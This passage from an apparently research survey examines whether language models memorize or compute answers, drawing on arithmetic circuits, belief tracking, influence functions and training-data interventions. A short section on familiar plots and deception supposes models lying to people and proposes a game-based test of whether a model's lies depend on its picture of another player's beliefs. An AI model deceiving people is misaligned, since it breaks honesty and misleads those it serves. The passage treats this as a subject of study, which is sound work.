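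Failed probes are no more conclusive. Shalev Merin made sets of ten questions that were identical except for one digit, and subtracted what the questions in each set had in common. The digit could then be read at the end of the prompt with an average accuracy of 79% to 88% in three models and higher in a fourth. An ordinary probe, which is applied to one question at a time, never exceeded 52% even after training on 45,000 questions, and scored below 30% in most tests. The digit was present, but the differences between questions obscured it.

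### Copied, mixed and computed values

Shalev Merin's protocol uses these near-identical questions, called minimal pairs, to find out what a readable value consists of. For a sum a + b, it has three main steps:

1. **Exclude copies.** The evaluator measures how well a probe could predict the sum from separate copies of a and b. Only accuracy above that level shows that the network has combined them.
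2. **Exclude general mixing.** A network can combine two numbers without adding them, and a rich enough mixture makes a + b and a − b equally readable. The evaluator therefore changes the operation in the question. A computed value should change with it.
3. **Test for use.** The evaluator replaces the candidate value with the one from a partner question, leaving the copies alone, and checks whether the answer changes as predicted.

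The second step compares how much of the variation in the network's activity each value explains, once the copies have been removed:

D₊ = share for a + b − share for a − b, on addition questions

D₋ = share for a − b − share for a + b, on subtraction questions

I = (D₊ + D₋) ÷ 2

Both differences must be positive, and *I* must be at least 0.30 of the average share for the value the question needs. Shalev Merin set the 0.30 threshold by simulating 420 networks that mixed their inputs without computing anything, none of which scored above 0.19.

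Ouro-1.4B passed this step on word problems that required a + b − c or a − b − c. Just before the last digit of the answer, a + b explained 0.6% of the variation on addition questions and a − b explained 0.4%. On subtraction questions, they explained 0.1% and 0.8%. I is therefore about 0.45 percentage points, or 0.64 of the average needed share of 0.7%. But replacing the value changed the answer in only about 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for random directions. So the value follows the operation, but it is unresolved whether Ouro uses it. Ouro might also have computed the final answer first, since adding c back to that answer gives the same intermediate value.

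The first version of the protocol compared probe accuracies, and it failed on a case where Qwen was about to write the sum. At that point the network held a distinctive code for each pair of digits, so a probe could read any function of the pair from it, including random ones. A model that looked up a stored answer for each pair would also need such a code. The revised version passed new checks in two pretrained models. In small transformers, however, it also detected computed values in places where the network did not use them, and only the third step of the protocol tests for use.

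Shalev Merin also examined two-step sums that Qwen answered without writing out steps. A probe could read the first result at the end of the prompt, but the model did not seem to carry it forward. When Shalev Merin replaced everything between the first equation and the token before the answer, Qwen gave the answer that a carried result would predict in at most 0.3% of pairs, compared with about 90% when the replacement was at one of the original digits. A second version of the test did not rule out a weak early answer. Qwen may combine all the digits late, or it may look up a stored answer for the three digits together, as Shalev Merin acknowledges. A lookup is plausible because single digits allow few combinations.

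### Following 36 + 59 through GPT-J

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) traces ordinary addition in more detail, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Razeghi and colleagues had found a 29-point accuracy gap on addition between common and rare numbers in GPT-J, so knowing how that model adds helps in interpreting such a gap.

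Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent each number as a point on a helix. The helix combines a straight line, which gives the number's rough size, with four dials that complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They propose that the models add by rotating these dials, much as Nanda and colleagues' small network did for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Numbers per turn | 36 | 59 | Total | What the total implies |
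|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 130° | 212° | 342° | It ends in 95 |

The straight line then separates 95 from 195. In GPT-J, the work happens in three stages:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for 36 and 59 to the last token.
2. Multilayer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for 95.
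3. Later layers convert that helix into the token "95".

As in Nanda and colleagues' network, the faster dials best separate neighbouring numbers. If all four dials counted equally, and each scored an answer by the cosine of its distance from the total, then the correct answer, 95, would score 4, while 96 would score 1.1 and 85 would score 3.8. A model with slightly noisy dials should therefore be wrong by ten more often than by one, and this pattern would be another way to recognize a computation from its errors.

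To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum. They then replaced the model's internal state at that number with one computed from a nine-term formula for the original number's position on the helix. This moved the model towards the original answer 86% as strongly as copying in the original number's actual state did. A polynomial with about as many terms moved it 37% as strongly. Deleting the helix damaged addition about as much as deleting the whole state.

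The interventions used only sums that the model had answered correctly, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B, which may also use other methods. Still, the results show that a model with a steep frequency gradient can have a general way to add. Less precise positions for rare numbers could cause the gradient, as the noisy encoding account predicts. All three models had more trouble with larger numbers, which are usually rarer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark did not compare the quality of the helix for common and rare numbers of similar size, which would test this explanation.

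### Many small rules

Nikankin and colleagues describe arithmetic in GPT-J and three other models differently. In their account, attention heads bring the numbers and the operation to the last position, where individual neurons apply simple rules. On 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron slightly raises the probability of some answers, and the model outputs 158 because their combined effect favors it most.

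About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. The team matched 91% of these neurons to a recognizable rule, then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On average, accuracy fell from 95% to 66% on sums where the rule applied, and fell less on sums where it did not. This is strong evidence that the rules contribute to the answer. The model often still answered correctly without one rule because several others supported the same answer.

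The rules also help explain the model's errors. Nikankin and colleagues found that slightly more rules, not fewer as they had expected, applied to the sums the model got wrong, but together those rules gave the right answer less support. When support is weak, the model could easily choose a neighbouring number or a more common one instead, although the team did not test whether rare numbers got weaker support.

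The two accounts overlap, because a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be described equally well as applying a simple rule or as reading the dial with ten numbers per turn. They differ on how the parts fit together. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose an orderly procedure that builds a representation of the sum and then reads it out, whereas Nikankin and colleagues propose many independent rules whose outputs combine to select the answer. Neither team found a separate stored answer for each pair of numbers.

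Models also don't seem to rely on stored answers earlier in training. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the first checkpoint at which it was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The rules accumulated gradually, and at every checkpoint, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. The model could still have memorized answers before step 23,000.

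Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to work in a similar way, with one path for the approximate size of a sum and another for its last digit. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. A model's explanation of its method is therefore poor evidence of what it does. The team also traced Claude's calculation of (4 + 5) × 3. Features for 4 + 5 promoted "9" as an output, but other features detected the pending multiplication and passed the 9 to it. The same addition features can thus supply either a final answer or an intermediate value.

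### When a lookup table counts as retrieval

A lookup counts as retrieval only when it answers the whole question. Claude's last-digit path uses a memorized table to look up 6 + 9, which would be retrieval if the question were 6 + 9 but is one step in a computation when the question is 36 + 59. The rules that Nikankin and colleagues call memorized can also be steps in a computation.

Claude's last-digit entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9 applies to 200 of the 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers below 100. A complete table of last digits needs 100 entries, compared with 10,000 for a table of full sums.

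The boundary between retrieval and computation is not sharp. A neuron that responded only to 36 + 59 would be storing an answer, unlike one that responded to any sum between 90 and 99. An evaluator can measure how many questions each rule the model uses covers, and test whether it still works for combinations absent from the training data.

If a model adds using a table of last-digit pairs, every sum of a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9 helps train the same entry, so a rare sum such as 76 + 89 should benefit from all of them. The frequency of the last-digit pair in training should then predict accuracy better than the frequency of the whole sum. If the model instead stores whole answers, the frequency of the whole sum should be the better predictor.

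### Tracking what characters know

Similar interventions can show how a model answers questions about beliefs. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 70B in detail and reported similar results for a larger Llama model and Qwen2.5-14B. They wrote short stories from a template. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. If a character could not know what a container holds, the right answer is "unknown".

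The team found a mechanism that they call a lookback. The model leaves a label next to a piece of information, keeps a copy of the label, and later uses the copy to find the information again. For the question about Carla, it works like this:

1. The model labels each character, container and drink by whether it came first or second in the story.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels of the character and container that belong with that drink.
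3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model matches their labels to those stored at "coffee". This tells it that the answer is the second drink.
4. It uses the label "second drink" to go back and fetch the word "coffee".

To test the last step, the team wrote another story in which Carla comes first and the drinks are different, so the right answer is "tea". They copied the model's state at the end of this prompt into its run on the original story. When they copied a state from the final layers, the model answered "tea". When they copied one from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer". The proposed mechanism predicts this, because the copied state contained the label "first drink" and the first drink in the original story was beer. A remembered answer from either story would not explain the result, since "beer" is the wrong answer to both.

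Another lookback handles what characters can see. When the story states that one character can observe the other, the model stores a label for that fact and uses it to attribute the other's knowledge to the observer. When this information was copied from a story where a character could see the other to one where she could not, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink.

These results show that a model can answer such questions correctly with a procedure that works for any names, containers and drinks, but not that it always does. The interventions used 80 stories from a single template, all of which the model had answered correctly. Characters in these stories either know what a container holds or have no idea. None has an outdated belief, as Sally does when Anne moves her marble. Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in BigToM, a separate set of stories, and Sahin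 and colleagues have since reported evidence of general mechanisms on the classic Sally-Anne task.

### Familiar plots and deception

The main lookback experiments did not compare common plots with rare ones. A model could track beliefs properly in an unfamiliar story and still have memorized how the story of Sally and Anne ends. Researchers who studied only invented stories would find the belief tracking but miss the memorized ending.

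A comparison would need pairs of stories with the same structure, one with a familiar plot and one with an unusual plot. Researchers could then copy the labels between stories, as Bayat Makou and colleagues copied internal states between prompts with common and rare words. If the model uses the same procedure for both plots, copying the labels should change the answers as predicted in both. If it retrieves the familiar ending from memory, copying should fail more often on the familiar plot. The model might also use the same procedure for both but do better on familiar plots, which would be a frequency gradient without retrieval.

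Prakash and colleagues give deception as one reason to study these mechanisms, because a successful lie is hard to recognize from a model's output. But their models answered questions about characters and had nobody to deceive. To mislead someone, a model has to represent what that person believes and use the representation to choose what to say, and it may be able to do the first without the second. One could test this by giving a model a reason to mislead another player in a game, then changing its representation of what that player knows. If the model's lies depend on that representation, they should change to fit the altered version. If they stay the same, the model may be repeating a familiar deceptive script.

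### Memorized answers that depend on reasoning

Each test so far has covered one kind of question. Other researchers have tried to separate memory from reasoning across a whole network, and their results complicate the idea that removing intermediate values should leave a retrieved answer intact.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, but gave false answers for 5% of the training examples. One example was 3012 + 2473 = 7143, where the true sum is 5485. Every digit of a false answer was wrong, so a model could reproduce it only by memorizing it. The models memorized the false answers and still added new numbers almost perfectly.

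The model seems to have computed at least part of the true sum before overriding it with the memorized false answer. After the third of four layers, the first digit of the true sum was readable in about half of the examples with false labels, and the memorized digit in about a tenth. In the final output, the model gave the memorized digit almost every time. The order of learning fits this explanation. Early in training, the model answered even these examples correctly, and only later memorized their false labels, which is the reverse of the order in grokking.

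A second experiment, again with some false answers, used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", where the mentor is the intermediate value. When the team removed the mentor from the model's internal activity, the model became worse at recalling false answers, though the effect was smaller than on correct answers to new questions. This would not be expected if the model had simply stored the false answers, because recalling them would not require identifying the mentor.

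Removal is therefore a weaker test than the table at the start of this section suggests, because both computed and memorized answers can depend on an intermediate value. Replacing the value is more informative. If an evaluator replaces the intermediate value, Adam's mentor, with another person, a model that computes should name the new mentor's crush. There is no reason to expect this from a model that uses the mentor only as a cue for a memorized answer. However, false answers may be a special case, because they conflict with the rule, while most answers that a language model could memorize agree with it.

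### A direction for reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a general signal that a model is reasoning. They ran four families of models on questions that seemed to require reasoning, such as school mathematics problems, and on questions that seemed to require recall, such as obscure facts. They then calculated

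direction = average activity on reasoning questions − average activity on recall questions

using the activity at the last token of each question. Activity along this direction separated the two kinds of question across subjects and languages. For one large set of exam questions, GPT-4o had rated how much reasoning each one needed. In Llama 3 8B, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with activity along the direction. Programming problems, which need both abilities, fell near the middle. Hong and colleagues also report that strengthening the direction improved performance on reasoning tasks.

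The direction may still reflect what a question looks like rather than how the model answers it. Hong and colleagues sorted the questions by what each seemed to require, so a famous mathematics problem would count as a reasoning question even if the model had memorized its solution. The direction works across languages and subjects, which rules out some superficial cues, but it could reflect whether a question looks like a problem to solve. A better test would use one kind of question and compare problems whose answers the model had memorized with problems it had never seen.

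*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) takes as given that a single direction can separate the two kinds of question, and examines whether that direction stays the same after further training. An evaluator using the direction as a detector would need to know this, because developers often update their models.

### Removing weights that few inputs use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorized text by editing a model's weights. They used curvature, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises as its weights move in a particular direction. A memorized passage has high curvature in a few directions, but these differ from passage to passage, so their curvature almost disappears when averaged over many texts. Directions that support many different texts keep a high average. The team therefore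 removed the directions with low average curvature from three layers of OLMo-2-7B.

The edit worked well on memorized passages. The model had reproduced 99.9% of a test set exactly, and afterwards it reproduced 3.4%. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
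| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The damage to arithmetic was quite specific. In one word problem, the edited model followed the same steps as the original up to 20 + 80 + 160, but then added the numbers incorrectly, giving 220 instead of 260.

One explanation is that the model had memorized its sums. Another, from Merullo and colleagues, is that arithmetic needs precise directions that the model uses for little else. The helix in GPT-J would be an example. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

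The method's results also depend on frequency, because it averages curvature over ordinary training text. Suppose the model uses one direction on only 1% of tokens, with a curvature of 1 each time, so the average is 0.01. It uses another direction on every token, with a curvature of 0.1, so the average is 0.1. The edit would remove the first direction before the second, even if the first performed a general calculation and the second did not. Low average curvature can therefore mean that the model rarely uses a direction, whether for retrieval or for computation.

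The results for facts are consistent with this. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the relation between companies and their chief executives fell by 78%. The ranking of relations reflects frequency only roughly, since the team took it from an analysis of a different model. But the edit did more damage to facts the model had probably seen less often. Since the model has to memorize all of these facts, the edit did not simply remove memorized content and leave the rest.

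To find out why the edit made the model worse at arithmetic, researchers could test the edited model on sums that appear in its training text and on equally difficult sums that do not. If the model had relied on stored answers, accuracy should fall mainly on the sums it had seen. If the edit removed a precise method of addition, accuracy should fall on both kinds.

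## Tests that trace or change the training data

Saying that a model retrieved an answer means that the answer was in its training text and that the model would not have given it otherwise. An evaluator can test this directly by removing the answer from the training data, retraining the model and asking the question. Tests on a finished model give only indirect evidence of what it would have done with different data. But retraining a large model is very expensive, so researchers often search the data, estimate its influence or compare saved copies of the model instead.

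### Leaving an example out

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorization by this kind of comparison. For a training example with input x and label y:

memorization = P(y given x, after training with the example) − P(y given x, after training without it)

The probabilities are taken over repeated training runs, whose results vary by chance. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized when the difference exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5.

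Suppose, for illustration, that one model stores products and another computes them. Both answer a common question correctly 95% of the time and a rare one 70% of the time, so they have the same frequency gradient. An evaluator then removes every copy of each question and trains both models again:

| | Accuracy with the question in training | Accuracy without it | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
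| Storing model, common question | 95% | 1% | 0.94 |
| Storing model, rare question | 70% | 1% | 0.69 |
| Computing model, common question | 95% | 94% | 0.01 |
| Computing model, rare question | 70% | 67% | 0.03 |

Feldman's definition of memorization leaves out only one training example. If the training text contains "12 × 12 = 144" a thousand times, removing one copy will change almost nothing, even in a model that stores the answer, so the evaluator has to remove every copy.

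The parts of the question must also appear elsewhere in the training data. If the removed line was the only one that contained 67, a model that computes the product would fail too, because it would have learned nothing about 67. It would then get a high memorization score even though it had never stored the answer.

A low score does not rule out a stored answer either, because the model may also be able to compute that answer. If the model has a 90% chance of having stored the answer and a 98% chance of computing it, the score is only 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018.

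Results vary by chance between runs, so the test needs more compute. With 20 training runs for each condition, the standard error on the rare question would be about 0.15, which is small enough to distinguish 0.69 from 0.03, but not 0.03 from zero. Barez and colleagues describe a more efficient method, called datamodels, which trains many models on random subsets of the data and uses regression to estimate how each example affects an answer. The same runs can be used to study many questions.

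### Searching for the answer

The easiest approach is to search the training text for the question and its answer. If the text contains neither the question nor a near copy, the model cannot have retrieved the answer. Finding a match doesn't rule out that the model computed the answer.

An exact search can miss a paraphrase, a different notation or a translation. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found answers to English factual questions in Spanish and Portuguese documents. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that models can also memorize something from several partly overlapping passages, so no single document has to contain all of it. A looser search can return false matches. When Ruis and colleagues searched for the steps of (7 − 4) × 7, any document that contained a 7 could count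 as a match, so they had to check the matches by hand.

*LUMOS* (2026) uses the public training data of OLMo 2 to compare questions the model was trained on with questions it was not. The mathematics problems in the first set include the GSM8K training set, and those in the "unseen" set include GSM-Symbolic. But GSM-Symbolic varies published problems, so an "unseen" problem may have a near copy in the training data, and may also be harder. The difference in accuracy between the two sets could therefore understate or overstate the effect of retrieval.

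### Estimating a document's influence

Influence methods estimate how an answer would change if a document were missing, without retraining the model. Most of them start from gradients. A gradient lists how much the model's error on a text would change as each parameter increases. Barez and colleagues give the effect of one training step on a document as:

change in error on the question ≈ −η × (question's gradient · document's gradient)

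Here η is the step size, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a network has two parameters and the step size is 0.01. If the question's gradient is (2, 1) and the document's is (1, 3), the sum is 5 and the error falls by 0.05. If the document's gradient is (1, −2) instead, the sum is zero and the document has no effect. A document about 23 × 19 can therefore help with 23 × 18 if both questions depend on the same parameters.

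Influence functions estimate the effect on the final model instead of on one step, which also requires an estimate of how the gradients change as the parameters move. Ranking the whole training set for a single question costs about as much as training the model. Ruis and colleagues therefore used a sample of 5 million documents, with 2.5 billion tokens in total. They ranked these by their influence on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model they used 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, which covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and linear equations. They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents:

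| | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions whose answer appeared | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions whose answer appeared | 7.4% | 0% |

The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed a method instead. Code or equations for calculating a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7-billion-parameter model, and for all 20 with the larger model. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Shared formatting explained some of this correlation, but similar-looking questions that required no reasoning mostly lacked it.

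These results favour the view that the model computes its answers, since a model that stored each answer would depend on different documents for each question. The main objection is that the sample left out most of the training text. It could easily have missed a particular slope problem, which may appear in only a few documents, whereas the height of Everest appears in a great many. Ruis and colleagues reply that the sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and that the documents containing them were not among the most influential.

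The study did not compare common numbers with rare ones, so it does not explain why reliability would depend on training frequency. It also used only tasks on which the models were at least 80% accurate, and left out the later training that taught them to follow instructions. A follow-up could test whether the same procedural documents influence the models' answers to questions with rare numbers and questions with common ones.

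### How far to trust influence scores

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, checked influence scores against retraining. They trained models of 86 and 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. They then removed sets of training passages, retrained, and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in error. The correlation was 0.17 to 0.22, near chance, over a full run of the smaller model, and 0.86 to 0.99 over stretches of 100 training steps in the larger model.

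Even accurate influence scores applied only to the training run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or training algorithm, the new ranking of individual passages was almost unrelated to the original, although the kinds of text that mattered most stayed the same. Worked examples and single-operation facts were more than twice as common among the most influential passages as in the full dataset. They were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful passages.

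Ruis and colleagues used a different method, so the failure over full runs does not directly apply to it. They checked their scores by removing influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data, which lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did. They could not repeat this check on the pretraining data. Their finding that procedural documents matter is more secure than the rank of any one document that contains an answer, because the finding concerns a kind of text.

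Some of the newest work estimates how training samples influence one part of a model. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the samples that most affected induction heads. When they retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters without the most influential samples, the heads formed later. The removed samples made up at most 10% of the data in the stretch of training when the heads form. Removing random samples made little difference, and duplicating the influential ones made the heads form earlier.

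In every case, the heads eventually reached about the same strength. No small set of documents was essential to them, as one would expect of a general procedure that many texts help to train. A model should not be able to learn a stored answer, by contrast, if all its sources are removed. Chen and colleagues also applied their method to OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but retraining those was too expensive, so they examined only the top-ranked samples. Their causal evidence therefore comes from much smaller models than the ones in which researchers have found arithmetic gradients.

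### Comparing checkpoints

Checkpoints saved during training can show when accuracy starts to depend on frequency. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 154 checkpoints for each model in the Pythia family, all trained on the same text in the same order. They repeated the first version of Razeghi and colleagues' arithmetic test and counted how often each number had occurred up to each checkpoint. Accuracy became correlated with frequency only after about 65,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and mainly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. The gap in multiplication accuracy between the most frequent tenth of the numbers and the least frequent tenth then widened.

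The smaller models showed little or no gradient because they rarely got an answer right, even with 16 solved examples in the prompt. Under both accounts, a gradient should appear as a model improves, since the model could store the common products first or learn to encode the common numbers first. The test's 5,000 products would take up little space even in a small model, so limited storage probably doesn't explain why the gradient appeared so late. But many of those products may have been too rare in the training text to memorize.

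The timing is also unclear. Nikankin and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B was already good at arithmetic by step 23,000, well before Biderman and colleagues saw its accuracy depend on frequency. If both results held for the same questions, that order would be hard to reconcile with early memorization of common answers. The two teams used different tests, so checking this would require running both on the same checkpoints.

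Checkpoints alone cannot separate the effects of component and combination frequency. A number common in the first half of the training text is usually common in the second half too, so the frequency ranking of the numbers barely changes while the whole model improves. The order in which abilities appear does not separate these effects either. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that memorization and generalization emerge in Pythia at roughly the same time, early in training.

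### A frequency threshold for facts

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, used checkpoints to study how frequency affects the form in which a model stores facts. For some relations, a single simple operation takes the model from the subject to the answer. With "plays the", for example, the same operation leads from Miles Davis to the trumpet and from Cat Stevens to the guitar:

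answer's representation ≈ W × subject's representation + b

The team estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation. They then edited a subject's representation using W and b, and measured how often the model switched to another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis.

The edits worked better for relations whose subjects and answers occurred together more often, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.66 with the subject's frequency alone and 0.59 with the answer's. Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time, on average, once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it did not matter whether the pairs reached this count early or late in training.

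A model can recall facts that appear in its training data far less often than the threshold. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. But edits worked on only 44% of these facts, so the model must often have recalled them in some less regular way.

A model has to store all of these facts, so the threshold does not distinguish retrieval from computation. It does suggest how frequency could affect a computation that looks facts up, since a model might answer a direct question about a rare fact yet store that fact in a form that a later step cannot easily use. The two-step circuits described earlier could fail for this reason, but Merullo and colleagues did not test two-step questions. Their thresholds are also averages over whole relations in three models, and are based on correlations.

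The same measurements can help evaluators whose model has public weights but secret training data. A regression fitted to OLMo estimated how often answers appeared in GPT-J's training data. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count in 65% of cases, compared with 42% when it used only the model's accuracy and the probabilities of its answers. Some estimates were far off, including one for the constellation Boötes that was 346 times the true count.

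### Holding out conclusions

When researchers train a model from scratch, they can make sure that an answer is missing. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, trained BERT on invented facts that followed logical rules and held out a tenth of the conclusions:

| Rule | Example | Precision on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | A married B, so B married A | 98% |
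| Implication | A dog is a mammal, so it has hair | 81% |
| Negation | Jupiter is big, so it is not small | 21% |
| Two steps | A is faster than B and B than C, so A is faster than C | 0.01% |

BERT must have inferred the held-out conclusions it got right, because it could not have stored them. Its correct answers do not show that it learned the correct rule, because Kassner and colleagues found that it treated nearly every relation as symmetric, including relations made up of random facts. Its failure on two-step questions does not show a general inability, because it succeeded when the data contained additional facts about the entities, and later transformers learned similar tasks from data with a higher ratio of inferred to original facts.

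In a separate experiment, Kassner and colleagues gave a much smaller BERT more facts than it could memorize and repeated each one between 1 and 100 times. It learned the frequent facts but not the rare ones, so memorization alone made accuracy depend on frequency.

### More training on the parts

Extra training on one part of a question should improve a model's answers to combinations it has never seen if the model computes its answers, but not if it only retrieves them. The retrained BERT models discussed earlier passed this test on subject-verb agreement.

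Kassner and colleagues found similar evidence in their work on negation. When they reduced the number of attributes, such as "big" and "small", from 1,000 to 125, BERT learned to apply negation to held-out facts. They attribute this to the smaller number of possible combinations. But each attribute also occurred about eight times as often, so BERT had more chances to learn which ones were opposites.

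Lee and colleagues tested the effect of parts on arithmetic. Their models saw single operations and problems that multiplied and then added, but never problems that added and then multiplied. The 152-million-parameter model nevertheless solved all 200 test problems of the missing kind. The team then went back to a checkpoint that solved only 17 of them and continued training with one kind of data removed:

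| Data removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random passages | 148 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |
| Code | 139 |
| Single-operation facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

After losing single-operation facts from its training data, the model solved 22 fewer problems, even though none of those facts contained a two-step answer. Removing worked examples had a much larger effect, but those examples also had the same layout as the test, so the model may have lost the format as well as the method.

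*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports related evidence from larger models. Qwen3 models fine-tuned on worked solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game that requires trial and error, did better on mathematics tasks than models fine-tuned on mathematics data without reasoning steps. The models already knew mathematics, so they may mainly have learned from Countdown to try several approaches before answering.

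### When storing rare items helps

A computation can even use stored items that appeared only once in training. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained small networks to add the values of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits. The others were ten unfamiliar characters, each with a value from 0 to 9 and each in only one training example. The test problems contained two of these characters, which never appeared together in training.

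Networks that processed each image separately had an average error of 0.14 to 0.18. Their error rose to between 0.6 and 2.9 when they were trained with strong weight decay to discourage memorization. A network that processed all three images together had an error of about 23 with or without strong weight decay. Storing a rare character therefore helped only if the network could use its value in a new sum. However, weight decay may have had other effects, and the networks that processed images separately had part of the solution built into their design.

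The single training example for each character would probably count as memorized by Feldman's measure, because a network trained without it would not have learned the character's value. The network still computed the sums, so a high score shows that the model depends on something in the example, which may be only part of the answer.

Feldman also explains why an accurate model has to memorize rare items. A learner cannot tell from a single example whether it will need that item again. In one calculation, a learner sees 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 possible items whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples appear only once, and a learner that does not fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Memorizing rare items is therefore not evidence that a model lacks a general method.

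### Choosing data to select an algorithm

Researchers have begun to use training data to control which circuits form. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) varied the training weight of tokens associated with repeated patterns in a three-million-parameter model. Induction heads almost never formed when these tokens had no weight, and they formed earlier when the tokens had two or four times their usual weight. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the heads had formed despite the missing samples, probably because much of the repetition remained in the data.

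In another experiment, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to say whether a sequence of brackets was correctly nested. Every sequence in the training data gave the same result under two rules:

- **Nesting:** every bracket closes in the proper order.
- **Counting:** the sequence has as many opening brackets as closing ones.

A model could therefore learn either rule and get every training example right. The test used sequences such as "))((", which the counting rule wrongly accepts.

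Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affected the complexity of the two solutions, meaning roughly how precisely the parameters had to be set. They then added more of the examples that should favour one rule over the other, and trained 100 models on each dataset:

| Training data | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With added sequences that are nested except for two extra closing brackets | 0.4% |
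| With added sequences whose counts are nearly equal | 49.7% |

Both rules correctly reject all the added sequences, yet adding the first kind led every model to count, and adding the second made nesting more common. With the second kind, Wang and Murfet had meant to make the counting solution more complex, but their measurements showed that they had made the nesting solution simpler.

More training on a type of input can thus change which rule a model learns, as well as how reliably it applies that rule. These models applied a general rule other than the intended one, but their perfect accuracy in training and 0.4% on the test could be mistaken for memorization of the training sequences. New sequences on which the learned and intended rules agree would distinguish the two cases, because a model that counts would classify them correctly, while one that had only memorized its training examples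 would have to guess.
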